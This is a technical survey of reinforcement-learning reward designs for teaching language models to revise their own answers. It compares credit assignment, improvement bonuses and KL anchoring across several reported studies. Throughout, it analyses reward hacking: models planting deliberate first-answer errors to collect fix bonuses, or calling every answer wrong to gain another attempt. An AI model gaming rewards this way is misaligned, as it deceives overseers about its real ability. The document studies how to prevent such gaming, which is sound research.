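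Potential-based shaping can still help an agent learn faster. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of each action's value. This gives the agent a head start but no lasting preference. The proof covers algorithms that store such estimates. RLOO and GRPO do not store them, so the proof applies to language models only by analogy.

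Under whole-trajectory credit, no other choice of rewards for the four outcomes can encourage correction without also encouraging planted errors. The copier and the corrector can have identical results on 80 of every 100 questions, with 60 staying right and 20 staying wrong. On the other 20, the copier is right both times and the corrector fixes a wrong first answer. The corrector can therefore earn more only if a fix earns more than staying right, and in that case the model also earns more by planting an error it is sure to repair. To encourage correction without rewarding planted errors, a designer has to stop the reward for a fix from training the first answer.

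## What training runs show about first answers

The formulas show when a wrong first answer earns more reward, but not whether a model will learn to give one. In some reported training runs, first-answer accuracy stays the same while revised accuracy rises. In others, first-answer accuracy falls below its starting level. A few papers conclude that the model deliberately makes errors so that it can correct them.

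Ordinary accuracy figures can show whether first answers have stopped improving or become worse. Falling accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has learned to make errors for reward, because the same parameters produce both the first and revised answers, and training on revision can damage first answers by accident. To show that an error was deliberate, a researcher also needs evidence that the same model could have avoided it.

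### How CoCoS weights the first answer

CoCoS offers the most direct test, because a single setting controls how much the first answer counts. Its reward is

(r2 − r1) + γr1

and this total trains both programs. Here γ is the weight on the first score. It resembles a discount factor, but it multiplies the earlier score instead of a later one. If scores are 0 or 1, a right first answer earns γ − δ on average and a wrong one earns ρ. Being right at first therefore pays only while ρ + δ stays below γ.

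Cho and colleagues compared four values of γ.

| γ | Reward simplifies to | Right, then right | Wrong, then right | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r2 − r1 | 0 | 1 | first scores often fell |
| 0.5 | r2 − r1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | both answers improved |
| 1 | r2 | 1 | 1 | the model did not learn to correct |
| 2 | r1 + r2 | 2 | 1 | training was unstable |

The formula predicts the fall in first scores at γ = 0. The comparison varied only γ, so the reward is the most likely cause. Cho and colleagues describe the model as deliberately lowering its first score, but their evidence is a set of learning curves, which can't show whether the model could have solved the problems it failed.

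At γ = 1, the two answers became tightly coupled, much as they did when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only r2. γ = 2 gives the strongest incentive to answer well at first, but it made training unstable. Cho and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of telling which answer earned the reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because training at γ = 0.5 also uses a single total reward for both answers.

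They chose 0.5, at which a wrong program followed by a right one still earns twice as much reward as two right programs. Right first answers earned more reward on average only because the models fixed few of their errors. The table gives results on MBPP's 500 test problems, with rates calculated from the published counts.

| Model | First answer right | Revised answer right | ρ | δ | ρ + δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
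| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.0% | 54.2% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.2% | 59.4% | 8.4% | 2.4% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 48.2% | 60.4% | 25.1% | 1.7% | 26.8% |

All three sums are well below 50%, so a right first answer earned more than an ordinary wrong one, by about 0.26 for the Qwen model. These figures only estimate the incentive during training, which used graded scores and randomly sampled programs. They also don't cover planted errors. With a break rate of 4%, a right first answer earns 0.46 on average, so planting an error would earn more whenever the model had a better than 46% chance of repairing it.

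In revision, the Qwen model fixed 55 programs and broke 9, which raised its accuracy from 45.0% to 54.2%. Among the methods that Cho and colleagues compared with CoCoS, the best reached 48.8% after revision, using a separate model trained only to correct. CoCoS also had the highest revised accuracy for the other two models on MBPP.

Training doesn't seem to have made first answers worse overall. First-answer accuracy rose in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. It fell only for DeepSeek-Coder on ODEX, from 27.3% to 26.2%, a difference of about five problems.

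The size of the rise is misleading, though. The Qwen model went from 9.0% to 45.0% on MBPP, but the 9.0% was measured after Cho and colleagues had fine-tuned it to write code in a form their software could test. Before that fine-tuning, it solved 43.8% when its prompt included three worked examples. Much of the increase may therefore be recovered ability. The same is true of DeepSeek-Coder, which had scored 46.4% with examples, but not of Llama, which had scored only 27.6%.

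### A fall that the reward did not cause

Turn-RL, one of Cho and colleagues' comparison methods, shows how easily a falling first score could be mistaken for a response to the incentive to start badly. They sampled the first programs in advance, kept them fixed, and trained the model only on its revisions, with the same reward as CoCoS. Because r1 was fixed during training, the model could not earn more by writing a worse first program.

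On ODEX, the Qwen model's first-answer accuracy still fell from 21.2% to 10.9%. That is about 45 fewer correct programs out of 439, far too many to attribute to the choice of test problems. Accuracy after revision was 24.6%, a gain of 13.7 points over the first answer and more than twice the 5.9-point gain with CoCoS. From these figures alone, a reader would probably suspect that the model had learned to start badly.

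The more likely cause is that training on revisions changed parameters that the model also uses for first answers. First-answer accuracy also fell for Llama on HumanEval, from 15.2% to 8.5%, and for DeepSeek-Coder on ODEX, from 27.3% to 23.6%. It rose in the other six combinations of model and benchmark, including all three on MBPP, which supplied the training problems. This suggests that the side effects were worst on unfamiliar tasks, although two of the falls were small enough that they might not recur in another training run.

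CoCoS, which trained both programs, kept the Qwen model's first-answer accuracy on ODEX at 23.0%. Leaving the first answer out of training prevents the reward from encouraging errors in it, but also prevents the reward from correcting an accidental drop in its accuracy.

### First answers that stop improving

The clearest stall occurred in the video model that Lin and colleagues trained with a one-sided fix bonus applied to both answers. The model had already learned the procedure from examples before this training began.

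| Benchmark | First answer, before → after | Final answer, before → after | Δ, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 60.4% → 60.3% | 60.1% → 60.8% | −0.3 → +0.5 |
| MLVU | 65.9% → 65.9% | 65.5% → 67.8% | −0.4 → +1.9 |
| LongVideoBench | 58.3% → 57.9% | 57.6% → 61.2% | −0.7 → +3.3 |

Final accuracy rose on all three benchmarks, while first-answer accuracy barely changed. The largest change in first-answer accuracy was a drop of 0.4 points, which is not evidence that first answers got worse. Lin and colleagues call this pattern "confidence erosion", where "confidence" means the measured reliability of the first answer, not the model's stated certainty.

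The stall matters because first answers could have improved. Lin and colleagues' own method started from the same model, used the same training questions and raised first-answer accuracy by about four points on each benchmark. But besides changing the reward, the method trained the model directly on correct answers from an earlier version and limited how far the first answer could drift, so the gain reflects the combined effect of these changes.

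Lin and colleagues changed only which tokens received which reward, so that the reward for a later correction no longer applied to the first answer. First-answer accuracy on Video-MME rose by 0.7 points. This is the best estimate of how much the incentive contributed, but they trained each configuration only once, and a difference this small could be chance variation between runs.

They propose two other causes. In *drift*, updates that improve revision also change first answers to questions that aren't in the current batch. In *interference*, the update that would improve the revision would also make the first answer worse. Neither requires the model to gain anything from a wrong first answer. Turn-RL's results on ODEX would fit drift well.

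The amount of training may also have affected the result. Each step used two questions with eight attempts at each, and training ran for at most 1,000 steps, so the model trained on no more than 2,000 questions. A reward of 0 or 1 gives little information per question. With a longer run, first answers might have improved or begun to get worse.

In a recent reimplementation of SCoRe, Abbasloo and Cheng trained two models three times each with an improvement bonus of α = 10, and compared them with models trained by other methods on the same questions. They measured first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks, sampling eight answers to each question. The table gives the averages and, for SCoRe, the standard deviation between training runs.

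| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 27.0% |
| One answer only | 54.1% | 37.0% |
| Second pass, no fix bonus | 54.2% | 36.9% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 36.9% |
| SCoRe, α = 10 | 55.3% ± 0.3 | 32.9% ± 3.7 |

On Qwen3-8B, SCoRe's first answers were as good as those from any other method. Similarly, in Kumar and colleagues' original test, the bonus didn't change first-answer accuracy. First answers also didn't get worse under Self-Disagreement, which gives a single total reward that is never higher for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping a right one.

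On Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe's first answers improved by 5.9 points, while the other methods gained about 10. This gap is uncertain because the three SCoRe runs varied widely. On a set of school mathematics questions, for instance, they averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, while the other methods scored between 82% and 85%. With only three runs, a four-point gap in the overall average would arise by chance about one time in five.

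During SCoRe training, 4.8% to 5.4% of the Gemma model's first answers were malformed, compared with less than 2% for every other method. SCoRe's schedule may explain the difference. Stage I, which keeps first answers close to those of the untrained model, took up 50 of the 100 training steps, so the other methods had twice as long to improve Gemma's first answers and teach it the required format. The malformed answers could also be planted errors, since they score 0 and are easy to repair, but the schedule is a simpler explanation.

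The Qwen model had the same even split, with 125 steps in each stage, yet its first answers didn't fall behind. That doesn't count much against the explanation, because no method improved Qwen's first answers by more than 2.3 points, so a late start would make little difference.

How much the bonus could have affected these first answers depends on how the training assigned credit. Abbasloo and Cheng describe the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns". This most naturally means that each answer was trained only on its own reward, as in the original SCoRe, so the model would not be rewarded for starting badly. If it instead means that the later reward also counted in full towards the first answer, the model would have had a strong incentive to start badly, and the good results on Qwen would be more surprising.

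### Weaker first steps without a bonus

Models that act over many turns, seeing the result of each action before taking the next, can show the same pattern even when the reward contains no improvement bonus. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained such models with GRPO and rewarded only the outcome of the whole attempt. In a programming task called DeepCoder-MT, that reward rose by 0.331 during training, while the average score of the individual programs fell by 0.097.

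Zhu and colleagues investigated where the improvement came from by putting the original and trained versions of a four-billion-parameter model in identical situations and sampling 16 actions from each. They scored programs by the share of tests passed. For FrozenLake, a game of crossing a small grid, they calculated the exact value of every move.

| Task | Situations where the trained model acted better | The same, just after an inserted error | Success after an error, original → trained |
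|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT | 46.8% | 67.3% | 22.9% → 38.5% |
| FrozenLake | 42.8% | 65.7% | 38.6% → 51.3% |

Training made the model much better at recovering from mistakes, but slightly worse at choosing a good action in general. Early in an attempt, it did little better than the original model and sometimes did worse. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the trained model's lead shrank, and on some tasks the original model did as well or better.

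These models had not made the inserted errors themselves, so the results show real skill at recovery. They also could not earn extra reward by making mistakes, because fixing them carried no bonus. The outcome reward put little pressure on early actions that the model could correct later. In programming, a rough first attempt may also be useful, because running it can produce information that helps with the next one, but a model that revises without feedback doesn't get this benefit.

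*Kevin* (2025) describes a model whose designers accepted weaker first attempts. They trained it to write programs for graphics processors and refine them over several turns. Scoring each version only on its own performance failed to reward poor early versions that led to fast programs later, so the designers also credited each version with a discounted share of later scores. Under the reward that worked best over eight turns, the model's first-turn programs were slower and less often correct than under the alternatives.

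The size of the reward for a late success also matters. *Progress-SQL* (2026) trains a model to turn questions into database queries, with feedback between attempts, and normally reduces the reward for each additional turn. Without that reduction, the accumulated reward kept rising, but the model came to rely on longer series of corrections. Its performance dropped sharply in the final test, which allowed only one attempt. The paper attributes this to weaker pressure on the first query, because a late correction then received the same reward as an early one.

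*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that training over several turns made models worse at answering in a single turn, though the decline was smaller when later answers earned less. Contrary to the simple account of credit, a version that reinforced the wrong answers leading up to a right one did slightly better than one that treated right and wrong answers differently. Reinforcing an occasional wrong answer may do little harm if the model also receives plenty of reward for right ones.

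When Chung and colleagues trained with multiple attempts and rewarded success on a later attempt as much as success on the first, the results on first attempts were mixed.

### Evidence of planted errors

The best evidence that a model learned to plant errors comes from the chart-drawing experiment by Tang and colleagues. The version trained with the bonus wrote much worse first programs than the version trained without it. The two versions differed only in the bonus, so accidental damage from training on revisions is a poor explanation for the gap.

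The revised programs scored slightly higher with the bonus than without it, which makes it hard to argue that the model had simply lost the ability to draw charts. The model saw the output of its first program before revising, but a program that crashes gives little help in reproducing a picture, so the model could probably have written the good program first. There is no test of the same model on the same charts without a chance to revise, which would help confirm this.

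The exploit that Abbasloo and Cheng noticed in their own codebase is weaker evidence, because they give no measurements of it.

In the other experiments, the way models handled their errors suggests that planting was not widespread. A planted error should be easy to fix, so a model that plants many should fix a large share of its errors. Lin and colleagues trained one model with the bonus and a protected model that had no incentive to plant errors. On questions where the models fetched more video frames, the two fixed almost the same share of their errors. They fetched extra frames on different questions, but a habit of planting should still have produced a larger gap.

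Two of Lin and colleagues' examples also show the bonus-trained model giving a wrong first answer and keeping it, with stated confidence of 0.90 and 0.70. If the model had made those mistakes in order to correct them, it would have corrected them. However, the examples were chosen to show the protected model succeeding, so they are weak evidence of how often the bonus-trained model keeps a wrong first answer.

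In the CoCoS results on MBPP, the Qwen model fixed 55 of its 275 wrong first programs. Leaving a program wrong earns nothing, so at most 55 could have contained a planted error that earned a reward, and some of the 55 surely had unintentional mistakes instead.

Some of the fixes correct mistakes that seem avoidable. The prompt for the misnamed function included the tests, so the model could have copied the correct name from them on its first attempt. In another example, the first program used a form of a text-editing command that the current version of Python doesn't accept, and the revision replaced it with a simple loop. A reward for fixes would reinforce mistakes like these, but untrained models make them too. They would be evidence of planting only if they became more common during training while the model's ability to avoid them stayed the same.

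## Choosing which answer each reward trains

A model benefits from planting an error in its first answer only if the reward for fixing it later also reinforces that first answer. Turn-wise credit prevents this by training each answer's tokens only on that answer's own reward. This removes the incentive to start badly, however large the improvement bonus is, but it also makes the bonus much less effective.

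### The four samples with separate credit

In the earlier group of four attempts at one question, two gave the right answer both times, one corrected a wrong first answer, and one stayed wrong. With one total reward and α = 10, the attempt that corrected its answer had an advantage of +1.70, and GRPO applied that advantage to both the wrong first answer and the corrected one. The table shows the same group with separate rewards, r1 for the first answer and r2 + 10(r2 − r1) for the revised one.

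| First → revised | First answer's reward | Advantage | Revised answer's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right → right | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | −0.50 |
| right → right | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | −0.50 |
| wrong → right | 0 | −1.00 | 11 | +1.72 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.72 |

Both wrong first answers now have an advantage of −1, so the update makes them less likely, even though the model later fixed one of them. The fix still has the largest advantage in the group. A right first answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, whatever the fix rate, the break rate or α.

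The two revisions that kept a right answer have negative advantages because the single reward of 11 raises the group's average to 3.25. This does no harm over many samples, since breaking a right answer would have earned −10, but it makes individual updates noisier. A trainer can avoid this by comparing each revision only with others that started from an equally good first answer. The two kept answers then have advantages of 0, and the two revisions of wrong answers have advantages of +5.5 and −5.5 before any scaling.

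Some trainers, such as Kevin's designers, give a first attempt part of the reward for later ones, because it can be useful without being right. Strict turn-wise credit does not reward a first attempt for helping later ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their separate updates give a biased estimate of the gradient of the combined objective, since they ignore the first answer's effect on the revision.

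It takes only a small leak to bring back the incentive to plant errors. Let g be the fraction of the revised answer's reward that also counts towards the first answer. If the model can answer reliably, a right first answer that it keeps earns 1 + g, while a planted error that it repairs earns g(1 + α). Planting earns more whenever

gα > 1

Kumar and colleagues' run with g = 0.8 and α = 1 was below that limit. With α = 10, any g above 0.1 exceeds it.

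### What the bonus still does

In SCoRe's reward, the bonus is α(r2 − r1), where r1 and r2 are the rewards for the first and second answers. Once the first answer is written, −αr1 is a constant, so the bonus's average effect on training the second answer is only to multiply r2 by 1 + α.

| First answer | Reward if the revision is right | Reward if it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | −α | 1 + α |
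| wrong | 1 + α | 0 | 1 + α |

The difference is the same in both rows, so correcting a wrong first answer and keeping a right one correct count equally at every α. A larger α only gives the revision more weight relative to the first answer and the KL penalty. If the trainer divides each answer's advantages by their standard deviation, much of that extra weight disappears.

The bonus has no effect if every sample in a group revises the same first answer and the trainer normalises the advantages. Suppose the model revises one wrong answer four times and fixes it once. With α = 10 the rewards are 11, 0, 0 and 0, and without the bonus they are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO turns both sets into advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Subtracting the average removes −αr1, just as it removed the draft score in DeepRefine, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + α. This assumes that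 the KL penalty is a separate term, not part of the reward.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) encountered this cancellation in *Listen, Critique, and Refine*, where they trained a model to speak in a requested style. The model listens to a draft recording, writes a critique and then records the sentence again. A separate program scores how well each recording matches the requested style. Because all 16 samples in a group shared one draft, rewarding improvement over the draft's score would have been equivalent to rewarding the new score.

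They therefore added the term tanh(10 × improvement), where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out for large values. If the draft scores 0.50, raising the revision's score from 0.50 to 0.55 adds about 0.46 to this term, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 adds only 0.02. The draft's score now matters because the reward changes fastest when the revision's score is close to it. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, tanh would make no difference in a shared group, since there would still be just two possible rewards.

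According to an AI judge, the trained model's second recording matched the instructions 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a model trained to record once and 61.5% for the untrained model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tanh term, because the model trained to record once also lacks the critique and second attempt.

Unequal rewards for fixes and breaks can still affect training, although some ways of normalising remove the difference too. CoFiRe, for example, gives a reward of 1 for a fix and −1.5 for a break. If one of four revisions of a wrong answer is a fix, subtracting the average reward gives it an advantage of 0.75. If one of four revisions of a right answer is a break, its advantage is −1.125, so the break counts one and a half times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation as well turns these advantages into 1.73 and −1.73, which removes the extra penalty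 for breaks.

This happens whenever a shared group contains only two different rewards. Graded scores preserve some of the intended difference, as does a third reward level, such as CoFiRe's −0.2 for swapping one wrong option for another. The simplest remedy is to subtract the average without dividing, as Lin and colleagues do.

### Checking the answer before revising it

In the two-answer procedure, the model has to produce a revision even when it has no reason to change anything. PAG, the method from Jiang and colleagues, adds a check after the first answer. The model goes through its solution line by line and ends with either "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". It solves the problem again only if the verdict is "wrong". The model receives no outside information, so this is still intrinsic self-correction.

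During training, each answer earns 1 if it is right, and each verdict earns 1 if it agrees with the answer checker. No credit passes between steps. The second answer can also earn an improvement bonus with α = 1. Raising α to 5 or 10 did not improve results, which fits the finding that α changes little except the weight of the revision.

The table gives first and final accuracy in percent. Results for the first two models are from a 500-problem MATH test, and the third column is an average over four mathematics benchmarks. Every figure is an average over 32 sampled responses per problem.

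| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| One answer only | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Plain two-answer training | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

PAG has the highest final accuracy in all three columns, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. On Llama, its correction gain is 1.6 points, half of SCoRe's, and its lead comes from better first answers. PAG also writes more text than the two-answer methods when it checks and then revises. To account for this, Jiang and colleagues trained a plain version that answers three times. It did better than the plain version that answers twice, but worse than PAG.

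Training made the 1.5-billion-parameter model much better at judging its own answers. The share of right answers it recognised as right rose from 52.9% to 91.2%, and the share of wrong answers it recognised as wrong rose from 4.4% to 65.8%. At the later rates, it correctly flags a wrong answer on about 25 of every 100 problems, yet revision raises its accuracy by only three percentage points. The model can evidently spot many errors that it can't correct, and changing how the bonus is arranged won't fix that.

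When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise every answer, even those it had judged correct, it soon went back to copying. Revising only after a "wrong" verdict avoids this, presumably because a model that has just judged its answer wrong has little to gain by repeating it.

### When a verdict earns credit for the next answer

Jiang and colleagues also tried crediting earlier steps with reward from later ones, and the model learned to call every answer wrong. A "wrong" verdict gives the model another chance to earn reward by answering again, while a "correct" verdict ends the attempt.

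A short calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the first answer is right with probability p, and later rewards count in full. Leaving out the bonus, the two verdicts earn on average

"correct": p

"wrong": (1 − p) + p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)ρ

The first term in the second line is the reward for an accurate verdict, and the rest is the reward for the next answer. With the invented test's fix rate of 15% and break rate of 3.3%, "wrong" earns more unless the model is over 97% sure that its answer is right. The better the model gets at keeping right answers, the closer that threshold gets to 100%. If the verdict gets no credit for the next answer, "right" earns p and "wrong" earns 1 − p, so the model does best by giving whichever verdict is more likely to be true.

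Two further experiments removed a step's own reward. In one, only the last output of each attempt received a reward, which also counted towards all the earlier steps. The model learned to call every answer correct, so it never revised. Its first answers kept improving on the training problems, much as they do in ordinary behaviour collapse.

In the other experiment, the first answer had no reward of its own but received credit for the verdict that followed. The model then judged nearly every answer to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues explain that it had an incentive to give arbitrary first answers, since an obviously wrong answer makes an accurate verdict easy. Final accuracy still rose normally, so a designer watching only that number would have missed the problem. The first answer received no credit for later fixes, so a deliberate error can increase reward even without an improvement bonus.

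The improvement bonus made little difference in PAG. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was 64.7% without it and 64.4% with it. Jiang and colleagues suspected that training weakened the bonus by normalising the advantages of answers and verdicts together. Normalising them separately gave 64.7% without the bonus and 65.2% with it. Their explanation is reasonable, since separate normalisation lets the bonus shift weight from the first answer to the second without the verdicts interfering. But the gain is only half a point, and two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by that much.

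### One reward for the outcome, or one for each step

Credit that reaches every step does not always cause trouble. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve a problem, check the solution and try again if the solution is judged wrong, as in PAG. They compared two kinds of reward. The outcome reward was 1 if the last solution was right and −1 if it was wrong, and they used it to train the whole text with RLOO. The step rewards gave each solution and each check its own 1 or −1.

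They also used the more careful baseline described above for the step rewards. Each step's baseline was the average reward of steps with the same history of earlier rewards. For example, a solution that followed one failed attempt and one accurate check was compared only with other solutions that had the same history.

| Starting model | After learning from examples | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
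|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 40.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 42.4% | 44.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3% | 62.4% | 62.0% |

These are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks. The outcome reward did about as well or better on every model. About half of its 2.1-point lead on Llama comes from three problems in a 40-problem contest set, so that lead is less impressive than it looks.

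Unlike PAG's accumulating rewards, the outcome reward gives the model no incentive to add unnecessary solutions, because an attempt earns at most 1 however many solutions it contains. It also includes no bonus for fixes, so the model gains nothing by getting its first answer wrong, although the pressure to get it right is weaker than with step rewards.

PAG's version with a reward only at the end stopped revising, while the models Ma and colleagues trained continued to correct themselves. This is probably because they were first trained on 3,000 to 5,000 examples of checking and correcting, which made useful revisions common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, step rewards and the outcome reward both increased the share of wrong first answers that the model fixed and reduced the share of right ones that it broke. Step rewards raised the overall accuracy of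 the checks more. The outcome reward more consistently improved how often the checks caught wrong solutions and how often the solutions they approved were right, and these two rates decide the final answer.

### Sharing one first answer across a group

If four attempts start from different first answers, the scores of the revisions depend partly on how good each first answer happened to be. Giving every revision in the group the same first answer removes that noise. It also keeps the comparison from rewarding a bad start, because every revision has the same start.

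*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple training method based on this idea. In the first step, the model answers each question several times, and GRPO trains it on whether those answers are right. The software then picks one of the answers at random, right or wrong. In the second step, the updated model revises that answer several times, and GRPO trains it on the revisions with the same reward. There is no bonus for improvement, and by the earlier calculation a symmetric one would have changed nothing.

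ThinkTwice improved both first answers and revisions compared with ordinary GRPO, which trains on single answers. Scores are the chance that at least one of four sampled solutions is right, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B, GRPO scored 62.2% before revision and 67.4% after it, while ThinkTwice scored 65.6% and 71.9%. For OLMo3-7B, GRPO scored 62.5% and 66.1%, while ThinkTwice scored 64.2% and 69.4%. Up to step 300, training Qwen3-4B with ThinkTwice took only 3% longer than with GRPO.

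The model's fix rate peaked about halfway through training, and its break rate fell close to zero in the second half. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the random choice of first answers, which gives the model mostly errors to correct when it is weak and mostly right answers to preserve once it is strong. They also had the trained model revise answers written by the other models. It produced the best results whichever model had written the answers, so its advantage in revision does not depend on its own better first answers.

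Some of the benefit of revising may come from having more room to write. Revising raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 56.0% to 64.1%, a larger gain than ThinkTwice's 6.3 points. Some of the trained model's revisions also finished solutions that the first attempt had left incomplete.

Tang and colleagues compared several of these arrangements on their chart-drawing task. In their turn-wise version, half the training samples were used to train the model to write first programs, and the other half to train it to revise a shared first program. The fourth column shows the change only for charts that rendered both times.

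| Training | First score | Revised score | Average change | Revisions that repeated the first program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised score trains both programs | 81.8 | 83.9 | +0.21 | 46.9% |
| Turn-wise | 82.7 | 83.4 | +0.05 | 63.0% |
| Revisions of a shared program only | 79.8 | 82.6 | +0.72 | 16.8% |
| Shared program, then both programs | 83.7 | 86.0 | +0.55 | 21.6% |

The model copied its earlier answers more with turn-wise credit than with any other version in the table. This is the main practical weakness of separate credit, which removes the benefit of starting badly but gives the model no new reason to revise. Tang and colleagues point out that before reinforcement learning, rewriting a program that already ran lowered the program's score on average, so the model did better by repeating it.

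Training only the revisions at first let the model get good at revising. The second stage then trained both programs on the revised score. This again gave credit to the whole trajectory, but without a bonus, a deliberately bad first program could not earn more than a good one. When Tang and colleagues added a bonus for improvement and half the first program's score to the second stage, 81.1% of revisions were copies and the revised score fell to 83.5. The model had already learned to revise by then, and the extra terms seem to have made it lose that ability.

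### Training one answer still changes the other

Training only one answer's tokens can also change the other answer, because the same parameters produce both. In Cho and colleagues' experiment with fixed first programs, training only the revisions roughly halved one model's first-answer accuracy on an unfamiliar benchmark. In other experiments, the side effect has been large and helpful.

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, trained the reflection a model writes between two answers, and neither answer directly. When the model fails a task, it is told that it failed and asked for a short reflection on what went wrong. It then tries again with the reflection in view. If the second attempt succeeds, the method rewards only the reflection, by giving every other token an advantage of zero. This is easier than intrinsic self-correction because the model is told that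 its first answer was wrong.

Bensal and colleagues tested this on two tasks, choosing and filling in software commands, and combining a few numbers to reach a target. First-attempt accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and task, by between 3.8 and 28.9 points. On the command task, Qwen2-1.5B went from 32.6% to 48.6% on its first attempt and from 34.8% to 52.9% on its second. They suggest that learning to reflect improves the model's reasoning in general. Reflections on failed commands may instead teach the model the exact format the test requires, which would help first attempts just as much.

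iGRPO relies on this side effect. Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026), in *iGRPO*, have the model write four drafts, add the highest-scoring one to the prompt, and train only the four new solutions that follow. After training, the model answers once, with no draft. One eight-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO with the same number of samples. On four other models the advantage was between 1.1 and 1.7 points.

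iGRPO doesn't train the model on its drafts, so the model can't earn anything by making them worse. But iGRPO is not a good way to teach correction, because the model can earn the full reward by copying the best draft whenever that draft is right. If each draft has a 50% chance of being right, the best of four is right 94% of the time. Most of the model's practice at fixing errors comes from questions where all four drafts are wrong.

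Separate credit doesn't remove these side effects, which may be why it helped little by itself in Lin and colleagues' video model. Their complete method raised first-answer accuracy on Video-MME by 3.9 points and final accuracy by 3.7, but separate credit accounted for only 0.7 and 0.8 points of those gains. The rest came when they added further measures to protect the first answer.

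## Protecting first-answer accuracy

With turn-wise credit, a weak first answer no longer brings extra reward. But training the revision can still make first answers worse, because the same parameters produce both. The oldest safeguard is a KL penalty that keeps the first answer close to what the model wrote before training. This penalty limits improvement as well as damage, and training collapsed in some small models that used it. CoFiRe, the video method from Lin and colleagues, protects first answers more selectively, and its first answers were about four points more accurate than its baseline's. Lin and colleagues did not test the simpler option of giving r1 a larger fixed weight.

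### Holding the first answer near its starting point

SCoRe's first stage uses a KL anchor of this kind to stop the two answers from changing together. Kumar and colleagues concede that the anchor may look like a poor choice, since a first answer with fewer mistakes should lead to a better second one, but they accept this drawback for one stage. They also suggest an adaptive version, which adjusts the penalty's weight during training to keep the penalty about as large as the revision's objective.

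The penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but it takes no account of which answers are right. Suppose the starting model answers one question correctly 10% of the time and another 90% of the time. If training raises the first figure to 90%, the KL divergence on that question is at least 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. The minimum is the same if training lowers the second figure to 10%. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty for either change is at least about 0.18. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about reward hacking, where a model exploits mistakes in the checker.

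How much the anchor holds back improvement depends on the reward for a right first answer. If that reward is 1, going from 10% to 90% right adds 0.8 to the average reward, far more than a penalty of 0.18 takes away. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty would be 0.88, which is more than the improvement adds. In SCoRe's first stage, a right first answer gets no reward, so even a small penalty discourages any change.

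The protection is also weaker than it sounds. By Pinsker's inequality, average accuracy can change by at most the square root of half the average KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 over the whole first answer limits the change to 10 points. But the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.004 per token, a 500-token answer has a total divergence of 2, which is too large for the inequality to limit the change in accuracy.

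An anchor can't replace turn-wise credit either. Under whole-trajectory credit with an improvement bonus of α = 10, a deliberate first-answer error that the model is sure to correct earns 9 more than a right first answer. Lowering first-answer accuracy from 90% to 10% would then add 7.2 to the average reward. The anchor would need a weight of about 4 to cancel that gain, which would also block almost any improvement. In SCoRe, turn-wise credit guards against deliberately weak first answers once the bonus is introduced. Cho and colleagues attribute that protection to the KL penalty, but SCoRe drops the strong penalty before it introduces the bonus.

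Replacing the reference model with the current one from time to time is one way to let training move the model further from its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares such resets with other KL schedules in training on a learned model of human preferences. Gradually reducing the KL penalty's weight worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference worked better still. A reset makes sense for first answers only after their accuracy has risen on held-out questions, because if it has fallen, the penalty will then keep the model close to a less accurate version of itself.

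### Why the anchor failed in small models

When Cho and colleagues ran SCoRe's first stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first answer's KL divergence rose sharply and the reward fell to zero. The same model did not collapse when trained without the first-answer penalty.

They blame the similarity of the model's two answers. When the revised program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first program in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The reward r2 pushes the model to write a different revision. But if the model produces both programs in nearly the same way, changing the revision also changes the first answer, so a penalty meant to limit changes to the first answer also limits changes to the revision.

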